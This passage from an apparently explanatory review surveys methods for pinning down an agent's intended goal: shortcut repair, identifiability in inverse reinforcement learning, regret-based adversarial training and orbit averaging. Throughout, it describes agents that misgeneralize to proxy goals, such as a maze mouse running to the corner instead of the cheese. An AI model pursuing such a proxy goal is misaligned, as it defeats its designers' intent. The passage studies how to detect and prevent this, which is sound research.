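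Takemura and colleagues tried the repair procedure on their eight benchmark tasks, allowing outputs to share labels. One or two pins were enough for each of the four arithmetic tasks. The driving task BDD-OIA and the Kandinsky task needed a pin for every output, 21 and eight respectively. The procedure failed on CLE4EVR and on the other driving task, SDD-OIA. Choosing pins at random repaired CLE4EVR in 80% of runs but failed on both driving tasks.

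The paper connects the failure on SDD-OIA with its proof that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. That proof concerns finding the fewest pins, so it cannot explain why the procedure failed to find enough. Any shortcut that satisfies the existing pins must be wrong at an output without a pin, so the procedure should finish after at most eight pins for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA. The cause may instead be how the experiments encoded these tasks.

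### Designing environments that reveal a reward

For rewards, a well-chosen environment plays the role of a well-chosen label. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can choose the environments in which it watches an agent. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally.

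Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* covers differences between rewards that do not affect behaviour in any environment. For example, subtracting 1 from the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states and dividing by 3 gives (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1), and an agent behaves the same way with either list. They compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. They also put the constant reward in this category, since no experiment can exclude it. *Experimental unidentifiability* means that two rewards lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any observed so far.

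In their example of experimental unidentifiability, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may be that only *x* is rewarding, or that another square *y* is too and the agent passes through *y* when it lies on a shortest path. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. One new maze shows that *y* is rewarding, and another shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

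An experimenter who can create any transitions between the states can remove all experimental unidentifiability. The method needs only two actions:

1. Divide the states into pairs. In each state, one action stays there and the other moves to its partner. The agent's choice shows which of the two it values more. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar contest among the losers finds the worst.
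2. Make the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise.
3. Raise the probability of the best state if the agent stays, and lower it if the agent gambles. Halving the range of possible values each time quickly locates the point where the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

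The same experiment tests all states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the desired precision. With 16 states, four rounds find the best state, four find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles determine every other value to within 0.01. Brown and colleagues' test of a robot's values uses the same gambles but needs only two environments, because it checks a reward the tester already knows.

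Experimenters can rarely change an environment so freely. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh propose choosing, at each step, the one guaranteed to exclude the largest share of the remaining rewards, whatever the agent does. They prove that this greedy method excludes almost as much as the best possible method, using only a logarithmic factor more environments.

They tested it in a grid of 100 squares where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, so it could not reliably distinguish the square worth 10 from one worth nothing. They report that repeated experiments with greedily chosen mazes were effective.

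More communication within one environment does not replace a second environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when there is only one task, the reward remains unidentified even if a person works alongside the machine and actively tries to resolve its uncertainty.

### Two environments or two discount rates

An observer who can't choose the environments may still have data from two different ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked when this is enough. They consider maximum causal entropy experts and rewards that depend on the state and the action. Let λ be the size of the experts' bonus for acting randomly. For a single expert with policy π, any choice of a number *v*(*s*) for each state gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly:

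*R*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)],

where E[*v*(*s*′)] is the average of *v* over the possible next states. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −*v*. With *n* states, the observer therefore lacks *n* numbers.

A second expert with the same reward gives a second formula of this kind, with its own unknown numbers. Both formulas must produce the same reward for every state and action, which excludes most choices of *v*. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if only a constant *v* can shape the reward without changing either expert's behaviour. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour in tasks that never end. Unlike in Amin and Singh's setting, the scale can also be determined, from the experts' randomness.

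*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. The requirement that the formulas agree is a system of linear equations with 2*n* unknowns, two for each state. Its *rank* is the number of equations left after removing, one at a time, any that follow from the rest. The constant always leaves one degree of freedom, so the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2*n* − 1.

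The calculation is simpler if both experts act in the same environment and differ only in their discount rates. One then subtracts the transition probabilities of one action from those of each other action, and the resulting table must have rank *n* − 1. Take two rooms, X and Y, and the actions "stay" and "switch rooms":

| Start | Probability of X, then of Y, after "stay" | The same after "switch" | Difference |
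|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Y | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |

The second difference is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1. This equals *n* − 1 for two rooms, and two experts with different discount rates are enough.

We can check this for discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose a change in the reward cannot be detected from either expert's behavior. Let *d* be *v*(Y) − *v*(X) in the first expert's formula and *d*′ the same difference in the second's. The reward for staying in Y rises by 0.1*d* more than the reward for staying in X under the first formula, and by 0.5*d*′ more under the second, so 0.1*d* = 0.5*d*′. Comparing "stay" with "switch" in room X also gives 0.9*d* = 0.5*d*′. Both equations can hold only if *d* = 0, so the change is the same for every action in both rooms.

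The method fails when the agent's actions do not affect part of the state. If X and Y are sunny and rainy days, both actions lead to the same probabilities for tomorrow's weather. All differences in the table are then 0, and so is the rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can determine the reward when the state includes such an *exogenous* variable. For example, an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day raises the return of all policies equally. This ambiguity does no harm while the agent cannot affect the weather, but the extra reward would matter to an agent that could choose a sunnier place to live.

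Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when two experts reveal enough to act well in a third environment, even if they don't fully determine the reward. They answer that a third expert acting there must add nothing to what the first two have revealed. Every reward that fits the first two experts then leads to an optimal policy in the third environment.

They checked this in a grid with wind, where the wind's direction is exogenous. Four experts with different wind distributions provided as much information as any number of experts could, and the reward learned from them gave the right policy for a new distribution. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, below the required 799, but their behaviour still determined the best policy in a third environment where productivity fluctuated much more. When the researchers also assumed that the reward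 combined three known quantities, such as sales and investment, the two experts' behaviour determined the reward exactly.

Both papers warn about measurement errors. A tiny error in the estimated transitions can change a rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for judging when to trust the result. The angle Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later introduced serves a similar purpose.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. An expert's last choice before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and the final payoff, while its earlier choices also depend on the rewards that can still follow. If the final payoff is known and the reward does not change over time, comparing early and late choices can separate the immediate reward from the value of later states. Cao and colleagues show that this works in a deterministic environment if the expert can remain in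 its starting state and can reach every state within *d* steps, provided the deadline is at least *d* + 1 steps away.

### Combining different kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data, such as demonstrations and comparisons, leaves less ambiguity about the goal than either kind alone if each distinguishes some goals that the other cannot. Otherwise, one of them adds nothing once data are unlimited. For example, an optimal expert's policy adds nothing to a Boltzmann-rational expert's policy in the same environment, because the Boltzmann-rational policy already shows which actions are best.

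Skalse and colleagues note that most data sources seem to have similar ambiguities when the data come from a single environment, so they expect more from data collected in several. At the delivery robot's training site, demonstrations determined only that ½*x* + ½*y* = 1, where *x* is the reward for ending on the path and *y* the reward for ending in the flower bed. People's comparisons between taking the shortcut and staying put lead to the same equation if they judge by expected reward. But suppose the shortcut ends on the path 80% of the time at a second site, and the expert's choices there show that taking it has an expected reward of 7. Then 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 7, and the two equations together give *x* = 11 and *y* = −9, which means the expert is working for the owner who minds the flower bed.

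### Making rare differences count

The training data may already contain situations that separate two goals, but too few to affect what the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this problem and a way to correct it. Most training methods maximise the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner may earn nothing in those mazes, but this lowers its average return by at most 0.01. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one. In a new setting where the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes, the same mouse's average return can be 0.9 below the best.

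The alternative is to minimise the largest possible *regret*, the difference between the best return available in a level and the return the agent gets. An *adversary*, a second part of the training system, looks for levels with high regret and presents them to the agent. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high only where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects those mazes until the mouse learns to find the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on every mixture of the available levels.

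The adversary needs to look for high regret, not just low returns. The return is also low in a maze where walls block the way to the cheese, but the mouse can't learn anything from such a maze. The best possible return there is 0, so the regret is also 0.

They tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and in the third the agent collected keys to open chests. The share of levels that separated the true goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture produced agents that pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key worlds and 1% in the dish world. (In CoinRun, as described earlier, 2% was enough to make a large difference.)

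The regret-based methods differed in how the adversary finds levels. One stores the levels with the highest regret and replays them. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also edits these levels to produce similar ones. In the corner world, all regret-based methods led to the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels separated the goals. When ACCEL was given the exact best possible return, it succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share of such levels, including one in 100,000.

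That knowledge is rarely available in practice, so a method has to estimate the best possible return, for example from the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In the key world, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. The levels that tell the goals apart there have many keys and few chests, and an agent seldom achieves a high return in them by chance. The estimated regret for these levels was therefore too low, and the adversary selected them too rarely.

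When no training level separated the goals, replaying levels could not prevent misgeneralization. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. In a further experiment they could, and this symmetry-breaking data allowed ACCEL to prevent misgeneralization even though the original mixture contained no separating levels.

### Finding out what to ask

Labels and new environments are most useful where the candidates disagree. Takemura and colleagues suggest *uncertainty sampling*, which means querying the output to which the remaining mappings assign the most distinct labels. In the four-digit example, this finds the intended mapping in two queries, the fewest possible. The strategy requires a list of the candidates, or at least a good sample of them.

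Several trained networks can take the place of such a list. If they all give the right answers but assign different concepts to an image, a person should label that image. However, networks that differ only in their random seeds may not be enough. In an experiment by Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, networks classified each of two handwritten digits as odd or even, but learned only from whether exactly one of them was odd. Exchanging "odd" and "even" for both digits never changes the answer. Of 20 networks, 11 learned the exchanged meanings, close to the half expected from an exact symmetry. The researchers then combined the networks into two groups of ten. One group happened to be almost evenly divided, so its predictions were appropriately uncertain. In the other, a majority had learned the exchanged meanings, so the group's average favored those meanings.

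BEARS, a method that Marconato and others published in 2024, trains several networks to disagree with one another. The version that Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested trains the networks one after another and rewards each new one for differing from the average of the earlier ones while still giving the right answers. The average of all the networks should then be uncertain about exactly those concepts that the right answers do not determine.

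Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's own proposal from 2026 reaches this uncertainty with a single network. Let *G* be the group of relabellings that preserve every answer, and let *p*(*c*) be the network's probability for the concept *c*. The method replaces it with the average over the group:

*p̄*(*c*) = (1 / |*G*|) Σ *p*(σ⁻¹*c*), summed over all σ in *G*.

If concepts 1 and 2 are exchangeable and the network gives them probabilities of 98% and 2%, averaging over the relabellings in *G* gives each 50%. Within an orbit, only equal probabilities stay the same under every relabelling in *G*. Averaging does not change the probability of any answer, because each relabelling only moves probability between concepts that lead to the same answer.

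They tested this with digits from 0 to 5. The network learned only whether an image showed a 0, one of the digits 1 and 2, or one of the digits 3, 4 and 5. The calibration error in the table is the gap between the network's confidence and how often it is right about the ambiguous digits:

| Method | Networks | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
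| The same network, averaged over each orbit | 1 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| BEARS, best setting that kept its accuracy | 5 | 99.7% | 0.102 |
| BEARS, stronger pressure to disagree | 5 | 67.8% | 0.185 |

The averaging method had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the correct group in advance, while BEARS had to find the ambiguity through training. The last row shows a risk of rewarding disagreement. When the reward was too strong, the networks also disagreed about things the data had determined.

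A designer can use belief spread evenly over an orbit to identify the concepts that need a label, but not to tell which member of the orbit is intended. The size of the orbit measures how many readings an answer leaves open for a given input, so the designer can look at the inputs with the largest orbits first.

### Alternatives that nobody has listed

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody must already suspect the wrong goal, or at least be able to list it as a candidate. A designer who hasn't considered that the agent might learn to go to the corner has no reason to move the cheese. Orbit averaging has a similar weakness, because it covers only the relabellings in the group it receives. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf gave it a group that exchanged 1 and 2 but not 3, 4 and 5, the network remained overconfident about those three. The share of correct answers stayed at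 99.6%, so the missing symmetry could not be detected from the answers. Including a symmetry that does not hold is easier to notice. A group that also exchanged 0 with 1 and 2 reduced the share of correct answers to 83.5%, although the calibration error stayed low.

A designer can exclude rival goals without thinking of each one. Labelling every output removes all shortcuts, including those nobody has listed, and Amin and Singh's gambles measure the value of every state. Both methods require more questions, and both still depend on a list, though of outputs or states rather than goals. If the experimenter's description has a single state for "at the cheese in the corner", no rearrangement of the states can show whether the agent values the cheese or the corner.

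Another reply is to let a machine search for the rivals. Takemura and colleagues' verification algorithm finds every valid mapping without hints about what might go wrong, if it has the constraints and the intended labels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based training goes further because it doesn't assume that anyone knows the proxy goal or which levels reveal it. They suggest that more capable systems should also be better adversaries, so the search could improve along with the agents it is meant to correct.

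The paper states two other assumptions that this search depends on. The separating situations must be available before deployment, for example in a simulator, and the reward must be correct in them. The second is demanding because designers are most likely to have written the reward carelessly for unusual situations. If the reward function mistakenly rewards reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret and the adversary finds nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as undecided in such rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty.

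Training networks to disagree doesn't require a list of rival interpretations or a reward for new situations, but it reveals only the interpretations that training happens to reach. A group of five networks would probably miss very rare ones, like the preference that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in one of 512 agents.

If the designer has no situation in advance that tells the goals apart, the agent can still ask for help when it meets one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work by Trinh and others, in which an agent detects that a situation is unfamiliar and decides whether an expert's advice is worth requesting. The agent does not need to know the alternative goals, but it must notice that something has changed. A mouse that has learned only to run to the corner may notice nothing unfamiliar in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else.
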